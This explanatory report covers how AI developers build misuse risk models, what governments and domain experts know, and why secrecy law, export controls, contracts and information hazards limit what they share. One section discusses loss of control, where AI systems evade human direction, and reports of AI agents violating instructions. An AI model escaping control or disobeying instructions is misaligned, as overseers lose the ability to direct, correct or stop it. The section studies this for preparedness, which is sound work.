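# How AI developers use advice from governments and domain experts who cannot share all they know

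## What is a risk model, and which parts can an AI developer not fill in alone?

Companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models (developers) try to work out before releasing a model whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by launching a cyberattack on a power grid or making a biological weapon. Many follow a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early versions in late 2023, and more than a dozen leading firms have since published their own, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

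Assessing risk requires facts that a developer does not have. A developer knows its own AI model well, but it seldom knows how many groups would attempt a given attack, where their attempts usually fail, or how much harm a successful one does. Government bodies and experts in fields such as virology or network defence know more about these things, but law, security and confidentiality limit what they may tell a company. A developer may therefore receive advice without the facts, sources and reasoning behind it. How much such advice can help depends on which part of the developer's risk model it informs.

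A risk model describes what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick set out these three questions in 1981. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns them into two tasks: scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which then attaches a likelihood and a severity to each path. The estimates need not be precise numbers. The UK government's National Risk Register, for instance, places risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of scored bands for likelihood and impact. Someone has to do both tasks, because estimates made without scenarios leave out whole pathways to harm, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh one risk against another.

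A capability test covers much less than a risk model. It sets an AI model tasks, such as questions about laboratory work or a hacking exercise, and produces a score. Touzet and colleagues insist that these scores are always inputs to a risk model rather than its output, because they don't measure harm or account for who would use the AI model or how well the target is defended. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related point in its voluntary draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Harming the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and an AI model helps with only some of them. Physical equipment or controls on dangerous materials may affect the outcome far more than the model's capabilities.

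Developers rely heavily on capability tests. Their frameworks typically contain what the Frontier Model Forum calls enabling capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which an AI model could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. Setting such a threshold requires a risk model, even an unwritten one, because someone has to judge that above the threshold enough people would try to misuse the AI model and enough of them would succeed.

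### Threat modelling

When a scenario includes a person or group that intends the harm, mapping it is called threat modelling. Developers adapted the practice from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts begin with preliminary research and conversations with experts to find risks that deserve closer study. Some start from a harm, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backwards to where an AI model could have helped. Others start from what the model can do and ask who might misuse it. The Forum considers threat modelling most effective when it combines both approaches.

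Analysts can study a risk more closely through forecasts, expert surveys, workshops with AI researchers and specialists in the field, and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack as it unfolds. The analysts gradually narrow the scenario, for example from "chemical weapons" to "a person of low or moderate skill gets help with a known chemical weapon". They then list the tasks that person would face, the model capabilities relevant to those tasks, and the other tools involved.

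NIST sets out a risk model as a threat profile, which describes the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. NIST wants developers to list these profiles before they train a model. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

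A threat profile describes a scenario but does not include the estimates that a risk model also needs. In nuclear engineering, analysts can often base estimates on records of how frequently components have failed. Risk estimation for advanced AI is a younger field, and its estimates are mostly qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts rather than from historical data. In those cases, experts are the main source of the estimates as well as reviewers of them.

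### A worked example

A common way to quantify a risk is to multiply the harm from an event by its likelihood. For attacks that many actors attempt repeatedly, the likelihood splits into pieces that different people can estimate:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × (probability of step 1 × probability of step 2 × …) × harm per success

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years. The probability at each step is conditional on the attacker having got through the earlier steps.

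In an invented example, 30 criminal groups each try to attack a regional utility, which supplies power or water to one area, twice a year. Each attempt has to get through three steps, which succeed with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives the attempt a 1.5% chance of success, so 60 attempts a year produce 0.9 successes on average. If each success costs $50M, the expected harm is $45M a year.

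Now suppose there are 60 groups. The utilities are as well defended and each group is as skilled as before, but the expected harm is $90M.

The calculation so far leaves out AI. To include its model, a developer compares the expected harm with and without it. The difference is the marginal risk, which the NIST guidelines address. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that tests show the model doubles the chance of success at the last step, from 0.1 to 0.2. The model would then add $45M of expected harm a year if there are 30 groups, and $90M if there are 60. A developer could therefore run the test flawlessly and still misjudge the added harm by a factor of two because it had the wrong number of groups.

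An AI model can affect other factors too. NIST distinguishes automation, which lets each actor make more attempts; attainment, which raises the chance that an attempt succeeds; and accessibility, which brings in actors who could not have tried before. In NIST's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. Work that took 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can in theory make 25% more attempts. The added risk is a quarter of the baseline, the level of harm without the model. For the invented utilities, that would be $11.25M a year.

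The same reasoning allows a shortcut for common kinds of cyberattack. NIST suggests starting from the total losses that such attacks already cause, which various organisations report, and scaling that total by the model's effect. A developer that trusted a published loss figure of $45M would not need to count the groups. The shortcut works badly for rare attacks, which leave too few records to give a baseline. It also fails for accessibility, because the people who matter there would like to attack but so far cannot, and so have caused no losses.

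The formula is also a simplification. NIST cautions that effects are unlikely to be linear, because additional targets may be harder to break into than earlier ones, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts at quantification tend to neglect dependencies, meaning how one probability moves with another. The utilities example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at the three steps with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.18, while the other half succeed with probability 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. The averages across all groups are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, but the expected harm rises from $45M to about $109M because the groups that do well at one step do well at all of them. A developer that knew only the averages would underestimate the expected harm by more than half.

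### Which numbers the developer lacks

The example makes it possible to sort the parameters, the quantities that someone has to estimate, by who could know them.

| Parameter (value in the invented example) | What the developer can find out | What others are better placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups (30) | Signs of misuse among its own users | How many groups are active, and how many more would like to be |
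| Attempts per group per year (2) | How much working time its model saves | How often groups attack now, including attempts that never become public |
| Step probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | How far its model helps at a step, under test conditions | Where real attempts fail against real defences |
| Harm per success ($50M) | Little | What an outage costs the utility and its customers |

Even the parts of a risk model that a developer seems able to fill in alone are less certain than they look. NIST notes that a company may be unable to reproduce a real attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, that imitating an attacker faithfully can be dangerous or unethical, and that results on one task may not carry over to another that seems similar. The developer can best measure the difference its model makes to a test subject or an automated agent in a controlled setting. Even estimating how that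 difference would change the success rate of real attacks requires outside knowledge.

NIST lists this gap among the main difficulties of managing misuse. Information about some risks, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, "may be closely guarded", and developers may lack both the expertise to assess these risks and access to people who have it. NIST's remedies vary by field, but its general advice for identifying potential misuse is to build threat profiles from real data, case studies or expert opinion, and to consider giving experts early versions of a model so that they can look for unforeseen harmful uses. NIST also asks developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist, which is the first factor in the formula.

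For chemical and biological risks, NIST divides the work between developers and US government bodies. Developers assess what the model can do and which barriers it might lower. Government bodies supply context on threat actors and scenarios, what affects success rates, and how likely anyone is to make an attempt. NIST also recommends panels that combine scientific and security specialists, and mentions structured elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. Developers should record where the experts disagree as well as where they agree.

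The advice on cyber risks draws more on open material: reported losses, public advisories on the methods of known groups, and studies of major past attacks. Where the data are poor, NIST suggests combining independent estimates from several experts. The greater use of open material makes sense because cyberattacks are frequent and many organisations publish figures on them, whereas NIST says the scarcity of historical data on chemical and biological attacks makes it hard to estimate even the baseline.

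This division of work is sensible, but NIST does not set out how to arrange it. It says only that additional context "may be available" to developers that work with the relevant agencies, and it leaves how public and private risk assessments could fit together to possible future work. It also lists detailed threat profiles and risk estimates for specific scenarios as information that a developer may wish to share only with a limited group, though these are what a developer would most like to receive from a government.

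The guidelines, numbered AI 800-1, also remain a draft, the second, from January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST wrote them, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, recorded no adoption as of December 2025. By June 2026 the centre's news list included two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final version of AI 800-1. The draft has no legal force and is best read as a careful statement of what US government specialists thought developers should do in early 2025.

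### Consultation, audit and regulation

A developer that asks a government agency how many criminal groups there are is consulting that agency. The developer puts the answer into its own risk model, decides what to do with it, and is responsible for the result. Outsiders can also audit a risk model or regulate the company that made it. People easily confuse these roles, partly because one government may have several of them.

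Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits on risk that society has set in advance. In the utilities example, a consulted agency might tell the developer that 60 groups is a better figure than 30. An auditor would ask why the developer had used 30, whether its tests support the claim about the last step, and whether it had allowed for skilled groups doing well at every step. A regulator would decide whether an extra $45M or $90M of expected harm a year is acceptable, and could delay the release if it is not.

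Advisers, auditors and regulators each need a different relationship with the developer. An adviser can do useful work while knowing little about how the company will use the advice, and does not need to be as independent of the company as an auditor. An auditor has to see the whole risk model, including the advice that went into it, and is poorly placed to judge a figure that the auditor supplied. A regulator needs legal authority, which neither advising nor auditing confers. So when a developer says it consulted a government agency, readers can conclude that the agency contributed something to the risk model, but not that it examined the finished model or approved the release.

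## What do government bodies and domain experts know that developers do not?

An adviser may offer a developer a finished risk model, or facts that nobody has yet put into one. An intelligence agency can know a great deal about one group's plans without estimating any probabilities, and a department with an elaborate risk model may have had to guess many of the inputs. The UK's national risk assessment, the methods of the nuclear power industry and a US assessment of bioterrorism are all established risk models, but a developer could borrow very different things from each.

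### The UK's national risk assessment

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious risks facing the country and publishes an external version, the *National Risk Register*. The 2023 edition was the first to draw directly on the classified assessment. The latest, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, counting 8 linked scenarios.

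Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". The owner then estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for a deliberate attack. Attacks get the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

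The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how risk owners estimate likelihood. For floods and accidents, they can use data and modelling. For attacks, they assess malicious actors' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, then combine these judgements into a single percentage. The percentage determines a score from 1 to 5, with bands of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A separate impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Panels from industry, academia, charities and government then challenge the scores, and a confidence rating records how good the evidence is. A future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

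A developer can use the register to check for types of harm it has overlooked and to see roughly how the government ranks one risk against another. The register is much less useful for filling in the formula for expected harm. Most of its likelihood bands span a factor of five, whereas the 30 and 60 groups in the utilities example differ by a factor of two. The percentage also refers to one severe scenario, so it leaves out milder attacks that might happen every month. And the single score hides the judgements a developer would most like to see, about intent, capability and vulnerability.

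Secrecy makes the public version even less precise. In 2023 the government grouped some of the most sensitive risks by theme and plotted each group at the average of its risks' scores. If a group contained a likely but minor attack and an unlikely but catastrophic one, the average would not accurately describe either.

Developers could also count AI's effect twice. Risk owners now have to show how long-term risks, including AI, make sudden events worse, so a likelihood in the 2026 register may already include some help from AI models. A developer that treated that likelihood as the risk without AI, and then added its own model's effect, could overstate the total.

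The UK government revises its risk assessment as it learns. After COVID-19, it replaced its pandemic scenario with a more generic one that allows for a broader range of outbreaks. It also concedes that no assessment can identify every risk, which is one reason it plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services.

### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

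The nuclear industry has a more detailed method, probabilistic risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues trace its systematic use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system could work or fail. To find the probability of a failure at a branch, they draw a fault tree, which works back from the failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

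Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps could then cool the reactor, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 bursts. But they share a power supply, which fails once in 1,000 bursts. The fault tree gives a total loss of emergency cooling in about 11 of every 10,000 bursts, nearly all because of the power supply. The reactor core would then be damaged about once in 900,000 years, and a second power supply would reduce that risk far more than a third pump.

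A full assessment covers thousands of such sequences and has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, level 2 how likely the containment is to fail and release radioactive material, and level 3 what a release would do to people and the environment. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined, did much to establish the method. Regulators also require operators to prove that a plant would survive a fixed list of severe accidents, however improbable.

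Developers can borrow the technique more easily than the numbers, which describe reactor accidents rather than AI misuse. The technique is good at exposing shared causes, such as a power supply failure, that make several safeguards fail together. Its estimates are strongest where analysts have operating records and component tests. Attackers, unlike pumps, also change their behaviour when safeguards improve.

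### The US bioterrorism assessment and its 2008 review

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used event trees to assess threats from people who intend to cause harm. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. The assessment was originally classified as secret.

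A contractor built an event tree that ran from the decision to attack, through the attackers' choices and the practical steps, to the consequences. Dozens of specialists supplied the probabilities at the branches, and separate simulations estimated how many people would fall ill. The assessment combined the two to rank 28 biological agents by risk. DHS meant the ranking to guide spending on defence and the method to be the basis for later editions.

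DHS also asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) severely criticised it. Five members of the review committee set out the main objections in a short article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The most important was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like earthquakes. The committee wanted analysts to work out what attackers would do from their goals and the defences they could see, so that the probability of a choice would be a result of the analysis instead of an input from experts.

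Suppose attackers are equally likely to target utility A or utility B, and succeed 40% of the time at either. The government then strengthens A's defences, and the success rate there falls to 10%. If attackers still choose each utility equally often, the overall success rate drops to 25%. If they notice the change and all target B, it stays at 40%. An AI developer that stops its model from helping with one method of attack faces the same problem, because some people will try another method.

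Parnell and colleagues also argue that the method makes risks look negligible, because multiplying many small probabilities gives a tiny number. They say it would have led analysts to dismiss the attacks of 11 September 2001. This argument is weaker than the first, because any one path among thousands should have a small probability, and the total risk is the sum over all of them. The method goes wrong if analysts judge paths one at a time, or if they spread probability evenly over options when a determined attacker would pick the best one.

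The committee also objected that the disease simulations needed values for which no data existed, so their detailed output looked more accurate than it was. It reported mathematical and statistical mistakes too. Officials who might have used the tool to compare defences could not see how it worked or easily try out alternatives. The committee concluded unanimously that DHS needed a better assessment and should not base future editions on the existing one.

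DHS (2008) disputed much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. It accepted only one of the alleged errors and said that error had not affected the results. DHS also said that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. It objected that the committee's preferred models assumed terrorists always know which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government could not always predict that. A realistic model would need data on what attackers *believe* would happen, and DHS said those data did not exist.

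An analyst who knows a group well can account for its goals in a single probability, which may be a fair forecast as long as nothing changes. But someone choosing between defences needs to know how the group would respond to a new one, and a single probability cannot show that. DHS was right that real attackers are not perfect planners. If only some of the attackers in the example notice that A is better defended, the success rate will lie between 25% and 40%.

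Later work has moved towards a compromise. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume each side knows what the other knows. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) still uses a chain of probabilities to calculate how likely a scenario is, but with values that can shift as the adversary changes.

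DHS said that it had already acted on several recommendations in its 2008 edition, and it budgeted for work in the 2009 financial year on models of attackers' decisions. It also promised publicly to put all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations into future editions, so it would judge which ones qualified. Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes made by 2008 would have altered the committee's verdict on the method.

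An official risk model can have legal backing, classified sources and dozens of expert contributors, and still be a poor basis for decisions. A developer that receives an estimate from one should ask whether the model accounts for attackers adapting to new defences and tools. An advanced AI model is one such tool, so a probability that experts settled on before it existed may no longer hold.

### Private information

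Governments and experts also hold facts that would improve a risk model no matter who built it. The most obvious is intelligence on hostile groups' aims and resources, which helps in estimating how many threat actors there are and how often they attempt attacks. An agency that follows particular groups may also know which ones combine money, skill and patience, a difference that average success rates hide. However, DHS described its own intelligence on terrorists' decisions as incomplete, and agencies presumably know least about people who have not yet come to their attention. Those people matter a great deal if an AI model lets newcomers attempt attacks they previously could not.

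Incident records may be just as valuable, because they show how often attacks happen and what they cost. Records of failed attacks are especially useful because they show where attackers get stuck. Victims, insurers, security firms and government agencies each hold some of these records. Touzet and colleagues cite a review that found a serious lack of data on cyber risk, partly because many organisations do not share details of their breaches.

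They also supply the number of attempted attacks, which developers cannot work out from the number of successful ones. One successful attack a year could come from 60 attempts or from 600. If an AI model raised the success rate to 5%, there would be 3 successes a year in the first case and 30 in the second.

Knowledge of weapons helps in estimating how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much harm would result if they all did. Someone who knows how a weapon works can judge whether an AI model's answer is correct, and whether it would help with a step that holds people back. A developer without that knowledge may test its model on the wrong things. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) goes further, claiming that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because these evaluations require very sensitive knowledge.

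Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Companies do test their models' hacking abilities, and the government acknowledges in the same document that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside AI companies. The government was also making the case for a new public body. The claim is more convincing where the law restricts the knowledge needed to write the test questions or mark the answers, as it does for much of nuclear weapons design. In cyber security, private firms hold much of the relevant expertise.

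Experts also have tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. A scientist may know that a procedure which looks simple on paper usually fails the first few times, and may recognise from experience what has gone wrong. A network defender may know which stage of an intrusion tends to give the attacker away. This knowledge helps a developer estimate how likely someone is to succeed at each step, and especially how much harder it is to carry out a step than to describe it. Much of it is not secret, but the developer has to draw it out by asking good questions or by having experts watch a test and comment on it.

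Experts' experience can also mislead. An expert's sense of how often beginners fail comes from beginners who had no AI model to help them when something went wrong. If the model is good at diagnosing failed attempts, the expert's estimate will be too high. Experts also know their own workplaces better than they know those of attackers. A virologist can say how hard a laboratory step is, but has no special knowledge of how many people would attempt it.

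### What the UK AI Security Institute draws on

Some government bodies combine several of these kinds of knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models but does not regulate them or take responsibility for their release. *Our Research Agenda* lists the institute's partnerships with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community, which the institute says give it "deep insight into existing threats". The institute works with government cyber specialists to identify dangerous scenarios and the capabilities an AI model would need for them. It also develops threat models for criminal misuse with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners.

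The institute found that automated tests often miss a model's full capabilities, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand. This gives it a better idea of what a skilled attacker could achieve. It also planned studies comparing less skilled people who use an AI model with others who have only the internet, which would help measure the effect on newcomers.

All this comes from the institute itself, which names its partners but doesn't say what they contribute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) is similarly brief, saying that the cyber security centre and defence science agencies "work closely" with the institute. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and its agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. An outsider can reasonably infer that security agencies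 shape its choice of scenarios, but it is not public whether they also provide figures, such as a number of groups or a rate of failure.

### Loss of control

For some risks, nobody has an established model to share. The clearest case is loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Researchers are still working out what the term should cover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and observes that discussion of AI risks often lacks concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm. Without agreed pathways, experts who estimate the probability of loss of control may have different events in mind.

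Governments have less of an advantage in judging whether an AI system might escape control than they do with terrorism or crime, because the system is the developer's own product and the developer probably knows as much about its behaviour as anyone. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. That warning is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it isn't an estimate of the risk. Scientists advising the United Nations reported in 2026 that evidence of AI agents violating instructions was accumulating, according to the news outlet Rudaw. Such cases may eventually support estimates of how often systems misbehave, but most would reveal little about how a small failure becomes a catastrophe.

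Official risk registers do not give developers the missing information. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term one, and assesses it by a separate method. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. The internal guidance for the classified assessment also appears to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to leave a risk out. A developer that cannot find a score for loss of control should therefore not conclude that loss of control is unlikely.

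Outside knowledge can still improve parts of the analysis. The AI Security Institute has borrowed fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis from older industries. In the latter, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for instructions that would be unsafe. Cyber specialists can estimate whether an AI system could break through a company's defences, even if nobody can say how likely it is to try. Operators of power grids or hospitals know how much harm a long disruption would do, whatever caused it.

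Security and emergency specialists can also help a developer prepare for loss of control without estimating how likely it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies an approach from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would show that a threat is developing and then watch for them. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time to notice it, though a sudden loss might not. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what governments and companies should have ready if loss of control happens.

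## What stops experts and governments from sharing what they know?

An agency may be allowed to tell a developer how many criminal groups attack utilities, but not how it counted them. In other cases, it may have to withhold the conclusion as well as the facts, sources and reasoning behind it.

| Limit | What it covers | Whom it binds | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification | Government facts, sources, methods and conclusions whose release could damage national security | People with authorised access | The official who classified the information, or a successor, supervisor or delegate |
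| US Restricted Data | Facts about nuclear weapons and nuclear material | People with access, and possibly anyone who works the facts out | Mainly the Department of Energy |
| US controlled unclassified information | Sensitive government facts that do not qualify as classified | Agencies, and outsiders who accept the conditions | The agency responsible for the information |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly defence, intelligence, foreign relations and crime | Officials, contractors and some recipients | Officials with authority to disclose |
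| Export controls | Listed technical know-how | Companies, universities and individuals | The government's licensing office |
| Contracts | Whatever the parties agreed to keep private | The parties | The party that the contract protects |
| An expert's own restraint | Anything the expert considers too dangerous to spread | Only that expert | That expert, or anyone else who knows the same thing |

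### Government secrets

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general US rules on classified information. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if the official can describe the damage its release could do. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including intelligence sources and methods, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. AI developers ask about much the same subjects. An official cannot classify a virologist's private knowledge of why experiments fail just because it is sensitive, since the government does not control that knowledge.

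A person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information to see anything classified. Agencies are supposed to establish that need before they begin the clearance process. A developer therefore cannot get a few employees cleared and expect general access to an agency's files. Those employees also cannot share what they learn with uncleared colleagues who maintain the risk model.

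An analyst who summarises a classified report has to carry its markings over to the summary, so a secret figure normally stays secret when someone copies it into an email. But the order also directs officials to prepare a less restricted or unclassified version whenever practicable. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance if there is an imminent threat to life or defending the country requires it. That exception is better suited to warning of an attack in progress than to sharing a parameter for a routine risk assessment.

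Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it, but a developer seldom knows which document to ask for. Intelligence agencies can also disregard requests from companies, because this part of the order only requires them to consider requests from individuals.

Information about nuclear weapons comes under a stricter system. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 places it in a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified or removed it. Such information is called "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone having to decide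 to classify it. Its classification also has no expiry date, whereas officials normally classify other information for 10 to 25 years. The Federal Register (2018) confirms that the Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data across the government.

The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applied to any person who might generate Restricted Data. An AI developer could conceivably do so by accident. If its model correctly answered a question about weapons design, the transcript might be Restricted Data. The developer could not easily find out, because an official who confirmed the answer would be revealing the secret.

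It is unclear how far the law binds people who never had access to government secrets. In 1979, the US government won a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled the question.

Some government information is sensitive without being classified. US agencies call it controlled unclassified information, and outsiders can often receive it without a clearance if they have a legitimate government purpose and agree to protect it. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* describes one type: unclassified facts about nuclear defence programmes that would make it significantly easier to produce nuclear weapons illegally or to steal or sabotage nuclear material. Controlled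 unclassified information may be more useful to an AI developer than classified information because more of the developer's staff can work with it, but they are still not allowed to publish it in a safety report.

In the UK, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. Other officials and government contractors generally commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. A developer's employee who receives protected information in confidence can also break the law by passing it on. Officials may share information as part of their duties, so the Act does not prevent them from giving authorised advice. But it has no public-interest defence, and an official who warned a developer without permission could not escape conviction by showing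 that the warning was useful. (Older Official Secrets Acts dealt mainly with spying, and the National Security Act 2023 replaced them.)

Export controls affect experts who have never worked for a government. They cover technical know-how for producing listed goods, including some weapons, materials and biological equipment. Under US rules, explaining controlled know-how to a foreign national can count as an export, even within the United States. Many developers employ people from many countries, so an expert may have to check the nationalities of the people they advise or obtain a licence. These controls would rarely restrict an estimate of how many groups exist, but they could restrict an explanation of why a production step fails. They generally exempt published information and basic research, though people disagree about what counts as basic. In 2012, the Dutch government made the virologist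 Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing a study of how bird flu could spread between mammals. He considered the study basic research and applied under protest.

### Contracts and personal judgement

Private companies hold many useful facts about cyberattacks. A firm that investigates break-ins usually promises its clients confidentiality, and an insurer has similar duties to its policyholders. These promises tend to protect the victim's identity and the details of the incident, so a firm may be able to say that most attackers fail at a certain step without describing any one case. The client can release the firm from its promise without government approval. Commercial interest is harder to overcome, because a company that sells information about threats has little reason to give it away. Consultants who advise several developers may also have signed agreements that stop them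 from telling one developer what they learned at another.

Experts sometimes withhold information that the law allows them to share. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. Pointing to a dangerous possibility that is already public creates an attention hazard, because it shows an attacker with many options which one to study.

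Fouchier's study shows how difficult these decisions are. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals publish the main findings of his study and a similar one without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. Withholding the methods would have reduced the data hazard, but readers would still have learned that the result was possible. Bostrom notes that this knowledge alone can make it more likely that someone will successfully repeat the work.

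Bostrom does not try to establish how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of sharing. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A conspicuous refusal to discuss one method with a developer could have the same effect if an adversary learned of it.

Voluntary restraint also fails easily when many people know the same thing. Suppose ten experts each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous fact is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer that keeps asking until some expert agrees to talk makes the problem worse, because it selects the expert least worried about the danger.

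### When the conclusion gives the secret away

Agencies often care more about protecting how they know something than what they know. An agency might have used an informer, intercepted messages, police files or a friendly government to learn that 60 groups attack utilities. A criminal who heard that number could not tell which of these sources it came from.

The fewer ways there are to learn something, the more its disclosure reveals about how it was learned. If only three people knew about a planned attack, a warning that described it would suggest that one of them had talked or that someone was listening to them. Precise numbers can also be revealing. If security firms have publicly identified 58 groups and an agency says there are 60, two groups that thought nobody had noticed them might realise that the agency had.

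Some conclusions are dangerous to share even if they reveal nothing about their source. If attackers learn that most of them fail at the third step, they know what to work on. Confirming that an AI model has solved a weapons problem correctly lets the user rely on an answer they would otherwise have to doubt.

A refusal to answer can also reveal information. If an agency answered whenever a model was harmless and declined to comment whenever it was dangerous, developers would soon learn that a refusal meant danger. The agency therefore has to refuse some questions about harmless models too. When someone formally requests records, the White House's 2009 order allows agencies to neither confirm nor deny that the records exist if their existence is itself classified.

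Under a newer US policy, the government might share a conclusion without its basis. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is over the threshold without learning what the test involved or which step of an attack the model makes easier. The developer would need to know that step to build a risk model.

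### What developers hold back

Developers also have secrets, which affect how much an adviser can help. Conversations with users may contain the earliest signs of misuse, but privacy law and promises to customers restrict what a company can pass on. Unreleased models are commercially sensitive and dangerous if leaked or stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that developers restrict outside access because they fear leaks of intellectual property, tampering with their models and exploitation by hostile states, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The study drew on 39 experts, had Google's support, and covered private evaluators rather than government bodies.

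Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the AI model and read its answers. At the highest, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internal workings, its full training data and the developer's threat models. An outsider with less access might therefore have to correct a risk model without seeing it. For example, an adviser who knows that there are 60 groups cannot point out that the developer has assumed 30 unless the developer reveals its assumption or asks the right question.

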